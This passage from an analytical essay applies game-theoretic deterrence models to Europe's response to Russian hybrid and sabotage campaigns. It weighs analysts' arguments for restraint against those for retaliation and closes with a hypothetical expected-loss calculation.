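In the repeated game, a challenger holds back to protect future cooperation. One participant in the exercises dismissed this idea, saying, "You do not try to entangle a fox in a henhouse." Rusinaitė points to Germany's energy trade with Russia, which did not prevent the annexation of Crimea or the invasion of 2022, and which Russia later used for blackmail by cutting gas supplies. The repeated game can account for this if the modeller includes what the defender would lose by ending the trade. When that loss is large, the threat to end cooperation is no more credible than the threat to retaliate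 in the small game. Rusinaitė expects dependence to work better on smaller states and on intermediaries, which most models leave out.

Her aim is also more modest than that of most models. She thinks it is unrealistic to prevent hybrid campaigns completely and wants to limit their scope and effects. In a model where the challenger either attacks or abstains, a campaign that shrank by half would count as a failure.

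Burchell's analysis puts more weight on punishment and calls for ways to penalize Russia in addition to building resilience. It describes the Russian campaign as more frequent, more physical and more overt. If Russia is taking less trouble to hide, doubt about who attacked cannot be the main reason for European restraint, and a model of willingness to retaliate would fit better than one of attribution. Germany, for example, publicly blamed Russia within about a month of finding a drone loaded with explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026.

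### Does restraint invite attacks?

In most current assessments, it does. Greene and colleagues think the Russian campaign is biased towards escalation and that its main danger is therefore what it may lead to by accident. Beznosiuk and Dixon (2026) argue in *Europe needs a new strategy for Russian grey zone aggression* that coordinating responses after an attack does not deter the next one. In *From shield to sword*, Brown, Kobzova and colleagues (2026) want Europe to go on the offensive in information, cyber operations, finance and the use of physical force. The same reasoning underlies the small game with a hidden type.

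The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a graduated menu of automatic consequences that Moscow would know in advance, from sanctions and expulsions to faster military deployments. This resembles the commitment that Baliga and colleagues found effective, but in their example the defender retaliated only after the clearer signal. Stray drones made up over a third of the incidents in one count, so if drones could trigger the consequences, Russia might be punished for accidents. Restraint would then protect it less from punishment.

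The campaign's limited results are an argument for caution. According to the IISS, sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025. A defender that is keeping what it values most has less reason to take risks. Retaliation could also set off the accidental escalation that Greene and colleagues fear. Cole (2026), in *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year*, relays a report that Moscow had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO blockaded Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

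The damage so far has been modest, but some of the attacks could have been much worse. The explosives at Leipzig did not go off, and Polish investigators believed that the charge near Mika was probably meant to destroy a train. CP24's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the IISS considers an attack with many deaths possible.

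A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the attacks cause a defender losses of 20 a year and carry a 2% yearly risk of a war that would cause losses of 1,000, for a total expected loss of 40. If retaliation halved both the damage and the risk, it would cut the expected loss by 20, so it would be worthwhile as long as retaliation itself added less than 2 percentage points to the risk of war. If it reduced both by only a tenth, it would cut the expected loss by 4, and the limit would be 0.4 points. The published counts give no reliable estimate of either the reduction or the added risk. They do support the complaint that Europe's present measures have not stopped the campaign. There is much less evidence that harsher measures would stop it, and the fall in Polish incidents is one of the few pieces.
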